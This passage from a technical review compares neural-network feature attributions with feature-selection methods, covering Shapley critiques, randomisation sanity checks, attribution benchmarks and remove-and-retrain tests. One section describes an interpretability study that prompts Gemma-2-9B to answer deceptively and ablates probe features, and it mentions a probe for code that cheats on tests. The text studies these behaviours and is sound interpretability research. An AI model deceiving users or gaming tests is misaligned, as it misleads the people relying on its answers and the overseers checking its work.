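Much of the dispute is about the word "relevant". A feature's Shapley value has to be zero only if the feature never changes the expected output, whichever other features are known. In the example, learning that $x_4$ is 1 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8. A defender of Shapley values can call this a contribution, even though $x_4$ makes no difference once the other features are known. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that users take the scores to show influence on the actual prediction, and that early papers on Shapley explanations described them in those terms. Each side is right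 under its own definition, but the practical complaint seems justified for a single prediction, because someone told that $x_4$ was the most important feature at $(1,1,1,1)$ would probably expect changing $x_4$ to change the prediction.

The complaint does not carry over to the global ranking of this function. These are new calculations over its 16 inputs, all equally likely:

| | Features 1, 2 and 3 (each) | Feature 4 |
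|---|---|---|
| Shapley value at $(1,1,1,1)$ | −0.12 | 0.17 |
| Mean absolute Shapley value | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Inputs where flipping the feature changes the output | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Output variance the feature explains alone | 2.6% | 23.1% |

Feature 4 is irrelevant at one input but matters at many others. A filter that scores each feature separately would rank it first, as the mean absolute Shapley value does, so the two lists would agree.

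The choice of $v(S)$ also matters more than the Shapley formula. If $v(S)$ is 1 when the features in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise, then at $(1,1,1,1)$ the same formula gives the first three features a score of one third each and feature 4 a score of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva propose a score that uses all the minimal explanations and gives irrelevant features zero, but they acknowledge that it is hard to compute for complex models.

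They also compared the SHAP software with exact Shapley values and found that the two almost never ranked an example's features in the same order. Their exact values assume that all inputs are equally likely, while SHAP software usually fills in absent features from a sample of data. This difference may explain some of the mismatch. For a large network, the SHAP ranking is an estimate even before anyone averages it over examples.

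### Rankings from networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attribution maps differ between trained and random networks, as Schuster and Boge argue they should. They took trained image networks, replaced the weights with random numbers one layer at a time, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes back only positive signals, hardly changed when the upper layers became random, but maps from plain gradients did. Maps from integrated gradients often still showed the object's outline, because the method multiplies by the input. A second test compared networks trained on real labels with networks trained on shuffled ones.

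Later researchers questioned how much the tests prove. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that the results partly reflect the image tasks, and used simple custom tasks to show that some of the conclusions may not apply to the methods in general. In 2023, Alexander Binder and colleagues pointed out that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact. Channels with large activations still tend to contribute strongly to the output, so even a good explanation should stay partly the same. Failing the test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared. They also showed that uninformative, noisy maps score well, since the noise before randomisation has little in common with the noise after it, so passing is only weak evidence for a method.

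In tabular data, the scale of the features can have the same effect as the outline in an image. In a linear model, a feature's mean absolute score is proportional to the absolute value of its weight times its standard deviation. If two linear models have independent, normally distributed random weights, and the features' standard deviations are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a factor of 1,000, the logarithms of the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.76, although neither model has learned anything. If the features are standardised, the correlation is zero.

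Untrained networks therefore offer a version of the earlier shuffled-label check that takes less compute. If their top-$k$ sets share well over $ab/d$ features with the selected subset on average, the trained network's overlap is meaningful only if it exceeds this higher baseline.

### How often attribution methods disagree

If attribution methods rank the same network's features differently, at most one of the rankings can be the one a selector should match. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 said they almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 said they often run into disagreements. The researchers then measured disagreement between six methods, using a range of models and four data sets, and found that it was common across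 types of model and data. In a follow-up study, 24 data scientists saw conflicting explanations, and 86% of the responses described either an arbitrary rule for deciding between them, such as choosing a favourite method, or no way to decide.

These findings concern explanations of single predictions. Global rankings may differ less between methods because individual differences can average out. Disagreement also does not prove that either method is wrong. Integrated gradients and Shapley values correctly measure slightly different properties of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, and redundant features allow more than one valid explanation.

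In *I Choose You*, Dietz, Schleicher and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing redundant features before training makes SHAP and LIME agree more. They used six selectors to choose ten features, trained models on them, and compared the top five features from each method. A shared feature counted only if both methods gave it the same sign.

On synthetic data, the selectors mostly helped. Dietz and colleagues started with data sets of 1,000 examples and five informative features, then added up to 50 more features. When the added features were exact copies, a selector that kept one feature from each correlated group gave the best agreement. A filter that scored features one at a time did worse than random selection, since it could fill its ten places with copies of one strong feature. When the added features were pure noise, the correlation-based selector reduced both agreement and accuracy,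 because noise features are uncorrelated and each one looks like a separate group.

Agreement between the two methods is a risky target because it can be higher for a worse model. When the added features were all informative, choosing ten at random gave the best agreement on the order of the top features, but accuracy dropped sharply. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a random choice may keep one strong feature among weak ones, so both methods rank it first.

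On three real data sets for detecting network attacks, the gains were small and inconsistent. On the CICIDS2017 data set, the selector that raised agreement most reduced the neural network's performance by about 5%. On another data set, agreement was already high with all the features, and some selectors lowered it.

Even the small gains may be overstated, because rankings agree more by chance when there are fewer features. Two random top fives share 7% of their features on average when drawn from 70, roughly the number in CICIDS2017, but 50% when drawn from ten. Requiring random signs to match as well lowers these figures to 3.6% and 25%. A slight rise in raw agreement after cutting 70 features to ten could therefore be a fall relative to chance. Random selection, which Dietz and colleagues included, also keeps ten features, so it is a fairer baseline than the full set. On the real data,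 no selector stood out consistently.

### Why related methods give the same ranking

Attribution methods can agree almost perfectly for reasons that have little to do with their reliability. In *MAC-Net*, Rahman, Orka and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict cognitive test scores from brain scans of 6,500 children aged about ten. The scans recorded activity in 94 brain regions under 19 task conditions, giving 1,786 features. They ranked these features with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and input×gradient, which multiplies each feature's value by its gradient. For each of three test scores, every pair of rankings had a Spearman correlation above 0.996.

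The mathematics leads us to expect something like this. Consider a network whose units output either zero or their input (the common ReLU unit) and which has no constant terms. Doubling every input then doubles the output, and in general $f(\alpha x) = \alpha f(x)$ for any positive $\alpha$. The gradient is therefore the same all along the straight line from zero to $x$, and the integral in integrated gradients has nothing to average:

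$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = x_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\alpha x)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The right-hand side is input×gradient. DeepLIFT's standard rule gives the same result, because each unit passes back either all of the difference or none of it. In such a network the three methods agree exactly, even if the weights are random. Rahman and colleagues' network has smoother units and constant terms, so the identity holds only approximately, but all three methods used the same zero reference and the same gradients.

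This agreement is almost as probable when the ranking is misleading as when it is right. Consistent with this, the correlations between methods were above 0.996 for both test scores, although the network explained 17% of the variance in one and 28% in the other. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement does not establish biological validity, and note that the exact order of the features varied between the held-out parts of the data. A method that masks features, or the same methods with another reference, would have provided a more demanding comparison.

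### Planted features among many noise features

Planted-feature tests avoid the question of which method to believe. Attribution did very well in the earlier tests by Suwa and colleagues, which had at most 100 features. In *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods*, Passemiers, Folco and colleagues (2024) made the task harder by adding noise features to bring the total to 2,048, with only 1,000 examples.

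Two of their data sets, RING and XOR, have two informative features each. In RING, an example is positive if its two features place it inside a ring-shaped band, so each feature alone carries some information, though its relationship to the class is nonlinear. In XOR, a continuous version of the familiar problem, an example is positive if one feature is high and the other low. Other data sets combine these patterns, and one adds two features with a simple additive effect (SUM). The network had two hidden layers of 16 units. The scores in the table are the percentage of informative features ranked in the top $p$, where $p$ is the number of informative features, averaged over all the data set sizes. The chance row is a new calculation from those sizes.

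| Method | RING | XOR | RING+XOR | RING+XOR+SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 18.2 | 18.2 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| Ten attribution methods on the network | 29.5–34.1 | 55.3–57.6 | 32.9–35.8 | 52.5–54.7 |
| Mutual information | 92.6 | 18.2 | 39.6 | 40.8 |
| mRMR | 100.0 | 11.4 | 81.7 | 74.7 |
| LassoNet | 34.8 | 81.8 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| Random forest | 100.0 | 54.5 | 88.8 | 85.3 |
| SHAP on the random forest | 100.0 | 40.2 | 81.7 | 78.3 |

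Attribution did much worse on RING than two filters, which found the informative features almost every time. It beat both filters on XOR, where mutual information did exactly as well as chance. LassoNet, a network with a lasso-like penalty that removes features during training, was the best method on XOR.

The ten attribution methods, which include integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, feature ablation and Shapley sampling, gave nearly the same results. Guided backpropagation, which had done poorly on the randomisation test, recovered 32.6% of the informative features on RING and 57.6% on XOR, about the same as the rest. Finding similar success rates across all ten methods on RING would not have revealed that most of the top features were noise.

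Passemiers and colleagues conclude that attribution methods for neural networks are still far from reliable. The benchmark supports this conclusion when the goal is to find informative features, but it does not show that the scores misdescribe the network. On RING, the network's predictions were close to guessing with more than 32 features. In a separate experiment on pure noise, the network overfit its 1,000 examples with only 64 features. A network that has memorised noise does depend on noise features, so a faithful attribution method should rank them highly. The last row of the table supports this reading. SHAP applied to a random forest recovered every informative feature on RING, because the forest had learned to use them.

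Passemiers and colleagues tested whether better settings would improve the network. After up to 12 hours of automatic tuning per data set, the AUC was still about 0.57 on RING and 0.58 on XOR with many noise features. A poor learning rate alone does not explain the failure, though another network design might do better.

Passemiers and colleagues found a different order on their 11 real data sets, where they kept each method's top features, trained a random forest on them and ranked the methods by how well it predicted. The random forest's own selection came first, with an average rank of 6.3 among 21 methods. Input×gradient (7.5) and feature ablation (7.6) also did well, and mRMR (14.4) was among the worst. The ranking exaggerates the differences, because many methods had nearly equal scores on most of the data sets, and a method that ran for more than three days received the lowest rank,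 which happened to mRMR twice. Testing the features with a random forest may also have favoured those that a random forest selects. The clearest gap was on MADELON, an artificial data set with 20 relevant features, where the combined performance score was 0.97 for the random forest's features, 0.83 for those from mutual information, and 0.61 to 0.65 for those from the attribution methods.

Genetic studies have far more features than this. In *A Reproducible and Unified Benchmark of Deep Learning Feature Selection*, Meng, Sun and colleagues simulated datasets with 26,000 gene measurements or 350,000 genetic variants. The datasets had 20, 100 or 500 causal variables, 1,000 or 5,000 examples, and seven kinds of relationship, from linear effects to interactions. One of their main measures was the share of causal variables in the top 2% of each ranking, which would average 2% if the ranking were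 random.

That standard is lenient, because the top 2% of 26,000 genes is 520 genes, so even a method that found all 20 causal genes would return 500 others. Even a ranking that passed the test perfectly might have few of a selector's 20 genes near its top. Computing time was also a limit, since LIME, feature ablation and occlusion all run the network many times on altered inputs and were too slow for the 350,000 variants.

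Two methods that select features while training a network, EAR-FS and GRACES, consistently performed best. GRACES was more robust, while EAR-FS needed much less computation. Older methods remained competitive when there were few causal variables with nearly linear effects. Meng and colleagues conclude that attribution methods are more useful for interpreting and auditing models than as the main way to select features.

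The results of the two benchmarks and the earlier tests by Suwa and colleagues are consistent if how well attribution selects features is limited by how well the network has learned the rule. In the earlier 50-feature XOR test, the network learned the rule and attribution found both planted features. On the XOR data of Passemiers and colleagues, most methods deteriorated sharply from 128 features upwards. Attribution can therefore beat a filter when the signal lies in an interaction and there are enough examples for the network to learn it. It tends to do worse than a filter when features are individually informative and there are many noise features relative to the number of examples, because a filter can test each feature separately while the network has to fit them all at once.

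Held-out accuracy is the first thing to check when a network's ranking and a filter's subset barely overlap. If the network predicts no better than chance, as on RING with many noise features, its ranking is of little use, even if the scores are faithful. If the network predicts well but the filter's features do not, as can happen with XOR, the disagreement more likely comes from the filter.

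## What happens when shared and unshared features are removed

The four views predict different results when an experimenter removes features, so removal tests can help decide between them. The two lists divide the features into four groups: those in both, those only in the attribution list, those only in the selected subset, and those in neither. For each group, the experimenter can mask the features in the trained network or retrain the model without them, and record how far performance falls.

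### Predictions for the four groups

Each cell in the table gives the expected loss from masking, then the expected loss from retraining. The comparison is fair only if every group has the same number of features, so random draws of that size represent the features in neither list.

| Features removed | Agreement supports the explanation | Different questions | No single correct list | Unreliable scores |
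|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both lists | Large, large | Large, large unless a substitute remains | Large, small | Same as selected subset only |
| Attribution list only | Small, small | Large, small for duplicates but large for interactions | Large, small | Same as neither list |
| Selected subset only | Small, small | Similar in both tests | Small, small | Same as both lists |
| Neither list | Small, small | Small, small | Small, small | Same as attribution list only |

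If agreement between the lists identifies the real signal, only the shared features should matter much, whether features are removed from the trained network or a new model is trained without them. If the lists measure different things, the trained network should depend on its attribution-only features, and retraining should show why the selector left them out. A new model can perform just as well without features that duplicate others, but it will perform worse without a feature that is half of an interaction the selector missed. If no single correct list exists, a new model can make up for the loss of any group, even the shared features.

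The last column covers the extreme case where the attribution scores are no better than random. The loss from masking a feature should then not depend on whether the feature is in the attribution list. Retraining cannot test whether the scores are random, because it does not involve the original network. On the original data, neither masking nor retraining can distinguish a shortcut from real signal, because removing either kind of feature lowers performance.

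Retraining without a set of features should rarely reduce performance more than masking them in the original network. The new model could always learn to treat the remaining features exactly as the masked network does, so if it performs much worse, its training has probably gone wrong.

The two tests give different results in the earlier duplicate example. The target is $3x_1 + x_3$, $x_2$ is a copy of $x_1$, and $x_4$ is an added noise feature. The network has learned $1.5x_1 + 1.5x_2 + x_3$, so its top two features are $x_1$ and $x_2$, while the selector keeps $x_1$ and $x_3$. Losses are given as percentages of the target's variance.

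| Removed | Group | Loss from masking | Loss from retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | Both lists | 22.5% | 0% |
| $x_2$ | Attribution list only | 22.5% | 0% |
| $x_3$ | Selected subset only | 10% | 10% |
| $x_4$ | Neither list | 0% | 0% |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Both copies | 90% | 90% |

Masking makes $x_2$ look more important than $x_3$, but retraining reverses the order. Retraining without the shared feature causes no performance loss, because its copy is still there. Experimenters can measure how much the two copies matter only by removing both, and the performance loss from masking them together is twice the sum of the losses from masking each alone. Experimenters should therefore remove close substitutes as a group.

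### Masked inputs that the network has never seen

A network may fail on masked inputs because masking removed information it needed, or only because the inputs look unlike its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separated these two effects on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, a trained network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Unfamiliar inputs therefore caused more than four-fifths of the fall.

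The result also depends on how the features are masked. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, lists the size of the pieces removed, the replacement value, and whether the test tracks confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. According to *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025), existing masking tests for images often fail to separate valid attributions from random ones.

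Masking a random group of the same number of features partly controls for the effect of making the inputs unfamiliar. The control is incomplete because top-ranked features may have larger values or stronger correlations than random ones, in which case masking them disturbs the input more.

### ROAR and the problems with retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed retraining as the solution, in a method they called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). In both the training and test images, they ranked the pixels with an attribution method and replaced the highest-ranked share with the average colour. They then trained five networks from scratch on the altered training images. Removing pixels according to a good ranking should lower these networks' accuracy more than removing them at random. On three image collections, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did no better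 than random. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar inputs, although the computation it requires has kept it to small-scale use.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the attribution method explained the original network, not the retrained ones. They argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs very probably mattered to the original network. This is reasonable, since the retrained networks should lose no more accuracy than the original would with the same inputs masked. If accuracy does not drop, the original network may have ignored the inputs, or the retrained networks may have used other inputs instead.

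An artificial example from Hooker and colleagues shows how easily people can confuse what a fitted model depends on with what a new model would need. Only four of its 16 features carry the signal, and they removed the other 12 first. A linear model quickly lost accuracy when they masked these features, but with retraining, accuracy held until they started removing the informative ones. Hooker and colleagues treat the masking result as a mistake. However, all 16 features contained the same noise, so the fitted model could use the 12 as suppressors to cancel noise in the other four. Both results were therefore correct, because the fitted model depended on the 12 features and a new model could manage without them.

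ROAR has further problems on images because it removes different pixels from each one, and the shape of the removed area can reveal the class, as a dog-shaped hole reveals a dog. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, credit this observation to Rong and colleagues. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, found that ROAR also leaves pixels with strongly negative scores, which still carry information about the class, because it removes the highest signed scores first. In one of their examples, with 90% of the pixels removed, ranking by absolute value instead brought accuracy to 6% below that of random removal.

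A comparison of global lists should mostly avoid both leaks, because the experimenter removes the same columns for every patient and normally ranks them by mean absolute value. The remaining problem is redundancy because, as Cai and colleagues point out, a retrained network can use information that the original network did not use.

Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the top-ranked features and retrain on those alone. This test directly compares how useful the two lists are. In the duplicate example, a new model explains 90% of the variance with the network's top two features and 100% with the selected subset. Hooker and colleagues had already tried the test and found that it barely separated the attribution methods. Cai and colleagues found that it consistently ranked integrated gradients first among three methods on three small image collections. They count this in the test's favour because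 theory led them to expect that order, but the evidence would be stronger if they had known the right order independently. On one large transformer network, integrated gradients did about as badly as a random ranking.

Cai and colleagues also suggest fine-tuning only the network's last layer on the reduced inputs. This uses 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, which makes it about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also leaves the hidden layers unchanged, so the network being tested stays closer to the original.

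Zheng and colleagues offer a different compromise, in which they fine-tune the network once on inputs with random parts missing so that it adapts to such gaps. They then never remove a larger share than was missing during fine-tuning. To check the method, they added increasing amounts of noise to an attribution method, which gave them a known order from best to worst. Their test recovered this order better than earlier tests did on images, text and time series. Its main advantage for the four groups is that one fine-tuned network can serve for all of them. If fine-tuning removed up to 10% of 131 features, the experimenter could mask up to 13 at a time.

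### A truthfulness probe inside a language model

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a removal test of this kind inside a language model. Language models pass text through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on those activations to detect a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true.

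A single activation usually has no clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a sum of learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes its purpose as separating concepts that individual units mix together. Researchers call these directions features too. They are inside the model rather than in its input, but their rankings can be compared in the same way.

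Tiwari and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, factual statements to label "True" or "False", with an instruction to answer deceptively. They used activations from layer 20 and an autoencoder with 16,384 features. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and activity $f_i$, and the probe has weights $w$, then the probe's score is approximately

$$w^\top h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w^\top d_i)$$

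where $h$ stands for the activations. The first ranking orders the features by $|w^\top d_i|$, which measures how closely each direction lines up with the probe. The second orders them by the average absolute gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False" with respect to $f_i$. The gradient ranking therefore corresponds to an attribution list. The probe ranking corresponds roughly to a selector's, since the probe learned from the truth of the statements and not from the model's answers, although it did use the model's activations.

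The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, compared with 0.61 expected by chance, so Kuncheva's index was 0.11. The Spearman correlation over all features was 0.10. The agreement was weak, but far too strong to be explained by chance.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activations and letting the model continue. Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing equal numbers of probe-only features changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the removals had not simply broken it. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller. Removing shared features changed 12.2% of the answers, compared with 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones.

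A further comparison used 16 features in every group, with averages over five repetitions:

| Features removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Features that best reproduce the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared features | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Top of the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Top of the gradient ranking | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.002 |

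Removing the features at the top of the probe ranking shifted the probe's score more than three times as much as removing the shared features, but changed only half as many answers. It also took away more of the activations' overall size (13.9%, compared with 5.7% for the shared features), so a gentler intervention does not explain the smaller effect on the answers.

We would expect the shared features to change the answer more than the probe-only ones, because the gradient ranking helped to define the shared group and measures how sensitive the answer is to each feature. This can't be the whole explanation, since the top of the gradient ranking did worse than the shared group. The shared features also came from further down both rankings, because the top 100 features in each had only 12 in common. So agreement between the two imperfect rankings did help to pick out influential features.

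But agreement between methods was not necessary to change answers. The features in the first row of the table changed the most answers, although the procedure that chose them did not use the gradients. That procedure searches for a small set of features that can reproduce the probe's score, accounting for how active each feature is. Removing the entire probe direction changed only slightly more answers (18.1%).

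Subtracting $f_i d_i$ has no effect when the feature's activity, $f_i$, is zero. Neither of the original rankings takes activity into account, so a rarely active feature can rank highly in either. Multiplying the gradient by the activity, as input×gradient does, would have been a fairer test of attribution and might have produced a different overlap.

Tiwari and colleagues also emphasize the direction of the changes. In a run with 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only four went the other way. However, the model had answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before any removal, so about 80 of the 90 changes would have gone from "True" to "False" if they had fallen on answers at random. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal did not make the model more honest.

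The share of changed answers also depended on how many shared features were removed. It rose to 31% with 96 features and fell to 10% with all 126, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the answer in the opposite direction. A comparison at only one group size could therefore be misleading.

The main results cover one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task. Tiwari and colleagues tried a second probe, which detects code that cheats on tests, but the autoencoder preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing autoencoder features then had almost no effect on the real probe, so they did not interpret the result. The experiment also had no group of gradient-only features and involved no retraining. It supports the prediction that shared features matter most to the trained model, but it cannot show whether other features could replace them.

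### Features that respond to a concept and features that change the output

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a different order. They studied four concepts in two small language models, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder. For each prompt, they traced which features contributed to a probe's score and which contributed to the model's next word. Removing the features that contributed only to the next word changed that word in 92% to 100% of cases. For toxicity and truthfulness, removing the shared features changed it in 17% to 78% of cases, and removing the probe-only features changed it in 0% to 25%.

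The attribution-only group, which Tiwari and colleagues had left out, was therefore the most influential in Palit and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments conflict less than they appear to, because Palit and colleagues counted any change of word, not just a switch between "True" and "False", and traced contributions separately for each prompt. A feature that supports one word can rank high for one prompt but low in an average over many. Their groups also varied in size between concepts, so we cannot compare their percentages directly with those from equal groups of 16.

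The effects of probe-only and output-only features were most clearly separate for toxicity in Gemma-2-2B. Removing probe-only features cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 but changed no words in the output, while removing output-only features changed every word and left the score at 101.8. For truthfulness in the other model, Llama-3.2-1B, removing probe-only features changed neither the probe's score nor the output.

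Arad and colleagues similarly distinguish input features, which respond to certain words in the text, from output features, which make certain words more likely in the answer. They sampled 6,800 autoencoder features from two Gemma models and found that few were strongly both. Input features were common in early layers and output features in late ones. They then tried to steer the model towards a concept by increasing the activity of one feature. At one layer, choosing features by their effect on the output raised their steering score from 0.293 to 0.546, a little less than double. The previously published score was 0.191.

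A learned feature can closely match a known one yet stay inactive when the known feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a toy network with 22 known features and looked for learned directions that closely matched them. In a poorly trained autoencoder, 17 of the 22 matches never became active when the feature was present. In a well-trained one, two matches stayed inactive. In a small check on GPT-2, an older language model, one of seven matches was inactive.

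Other features respond to the wrong thing, such as particular words instead of reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a simple test of features that seem to represent reasoning. The experimenters insert a few of the words that most activate a feature into text that contains no reasoning. If the feature becomes much more active, it probably detects the words. Tiwari and colleagues, who cite this work, report that such features frequently reflect vocabulary. This reliance on vocabulary is the autoencoder version of a shortcut, and a removal test alone would not reveal it.

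A feature that affects a model's output may not have the same effect in every context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same feature in many contexts and compared how the output changed. Few features pushed the output in one consistent direction. Features involved in copying or rule-following had especially scattered effects, which makes sense because the word to copy differs from prompt to prompt.

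Removing one feature at a time can also miss an effect completely. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports three features that could substitute for one another. Suppressing any one of them did not affect the model's answers to unrelated tasks, but suppressing all three turned those answers into placeholder text.

### Whether the probe was a good selector

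The way researchers fit a probe can determine which features it favours. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that an ordinary least-squares probe puts too much weight on directions that barely vary. For uncorrelated directions, the weight on direction $v$ is

$$w_v = \frac{\mathrm{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2 + \lambda/n}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}_{vf}$ is the direction's covariance with the target, $\sigma_v^2$ its variance, $n$ the number of examples and $\lambda$ the strength of a squared-weight penalty. In a finite sample, even an irrelevant direction has a small covariance by chance, typically $\sigma_v/\sqrt{n}$ for a target with variance 1. Without a penalty, its weight is therefore about $1/(\sigma_v\sqrt{n})$. With 8,000 examples, this is 0.011 for a direction with a standard deviation of 1, but 1.1 for one with a standard deviation of 0.01.

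Emneby and colleagues confirmed the effect with a probe for people's birth years in Llama-2-7B. They replaced the activation along the probe's direction with its value for a person born in another decade, and checked whether the model's answer moved to that decade. The unpenalised probe fitted the birth years best, but intervening along its direction left an error of 13.7, the same as no intervention. A penalised probe fitted them less well but reduced the error to 7.1. A direction trained specifically to change the answer reduced it to 6.4.

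A low overlap could therefore reflect a badly fitted probe. Tiwari and colleagues also considered a logistic probe, but its top 30 features depended heavily on the penalty. The lists from the weakest and strongest penalties shared only about four features (a Jaccard index of 0.07), although accuracy stayed at 98% or above. The researchers chose a probe that has no penalty to set. It is fitted by regressing the activations on the truth labels, instead of the reverse, so it should largely avoid the problem with quiet directions.

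Removing even a good probe's direction may leave the information in the model. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) removed probe directions from small sequence models, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's accuracy was still 100% in one model, and in another it was 98.8%, compared with 98.7% before the removal. As with duplicated input features, the new probe can read a copy of the information that the old one did not use. The model may depend on either copy, so the size of the change in its answers does not show whether it needs the variable.

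Jiang therefore kept removing directions until no linear probe did better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy as a result, but less than 3% when Jiang removed equally many random directions instead. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the whole truth direction, 18.1% of answers changed, which may similarly understate how much the model relies on information about truth. Refitting the probe serves the same purpose for activations as retraining does for input features, but takes a tiny fraction of the compute.

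### An order of tests for a low overlap

The checks that take the least work should come first, because they can make the more demanding ones unnecessary. Suppose a network predicts a disease from 200 features with an AUC of 0.85 on held-out patients. Its top 20 features by attribution and the 20 chosen by the selection method have six in common.

Two random lists of 20 features from a pool of 200 would share $20 \times 20/200 = 2$ features on average, and six or more in about 0.7% of comparisons. These lists share six, so they agree more than random lists usually do, but Kuncheva's index is only 0.22. If they had shared two or three, the next step would have been to check whether the selector chooses features consistently.

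The overlap between the two methods is also limited by how well each method agrees with itself when the analyst reruns it on different resamples of the patients. Suppose two runs of the network share 14 of their top 20 features on average, two runs of the selector share 12, and the overlap between the methods remains six. The highest possible average overlap between the methods is then $\sqrt{14 \times 12}$, or about 13. Instability can therefore explain a drop from 20 shared features to about 13, but not the further drop to six.

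Some of the 14 features unique to each list may be correlated substitutes for features in the other. If five in each list have a partner in the other with a correlation above 0.9, counting these pairs as matches raises the overlap from six to 11 and leaves nine features in each list without a counterpart. The analyst should recompute the chance level for this adjusted count.

These nine and nine are the groups to remove, along with several random groups of nine from the features in neither list. Suppose the AUC falls as follows:

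| Features removed | AUC after masking | AUC after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nine only in the attribution list | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Nine only in the selected subset | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Nine in neither list (average) | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The network depends on the nine features that the selector left out, so the attribution method has passed its test. A new model does not need those features, so the selector was not wrong to omit them. The analyst should repeat the retraining with several random seeds, because a difference smaller than the usual variation between networks could come from the seed alone.

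To find out where the replacement information comes from, the analyst can retrain without any of the 34 features that appear in either list. If the AUC now drops to 0.70, the two lists contained much the same information, in combinations of features that the pairwise correlations had missed. If it stays near 0.85, the information is spread across so many features that no list of 20 could be the only correct one.

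If retraining without the attribution-only features had also lowered the AUC to 0.78, the selector would have missed information that the remaining features do not supply, such as an interaction. If masking the attribution-only features had lowered the AUC no more than masking random features, the most likely explanation would be that the attribution scores were inaccurate. The analyst could then repeat the ranking with another reference input and a method that does not rely on gradients, and mask the new top features in the same network.
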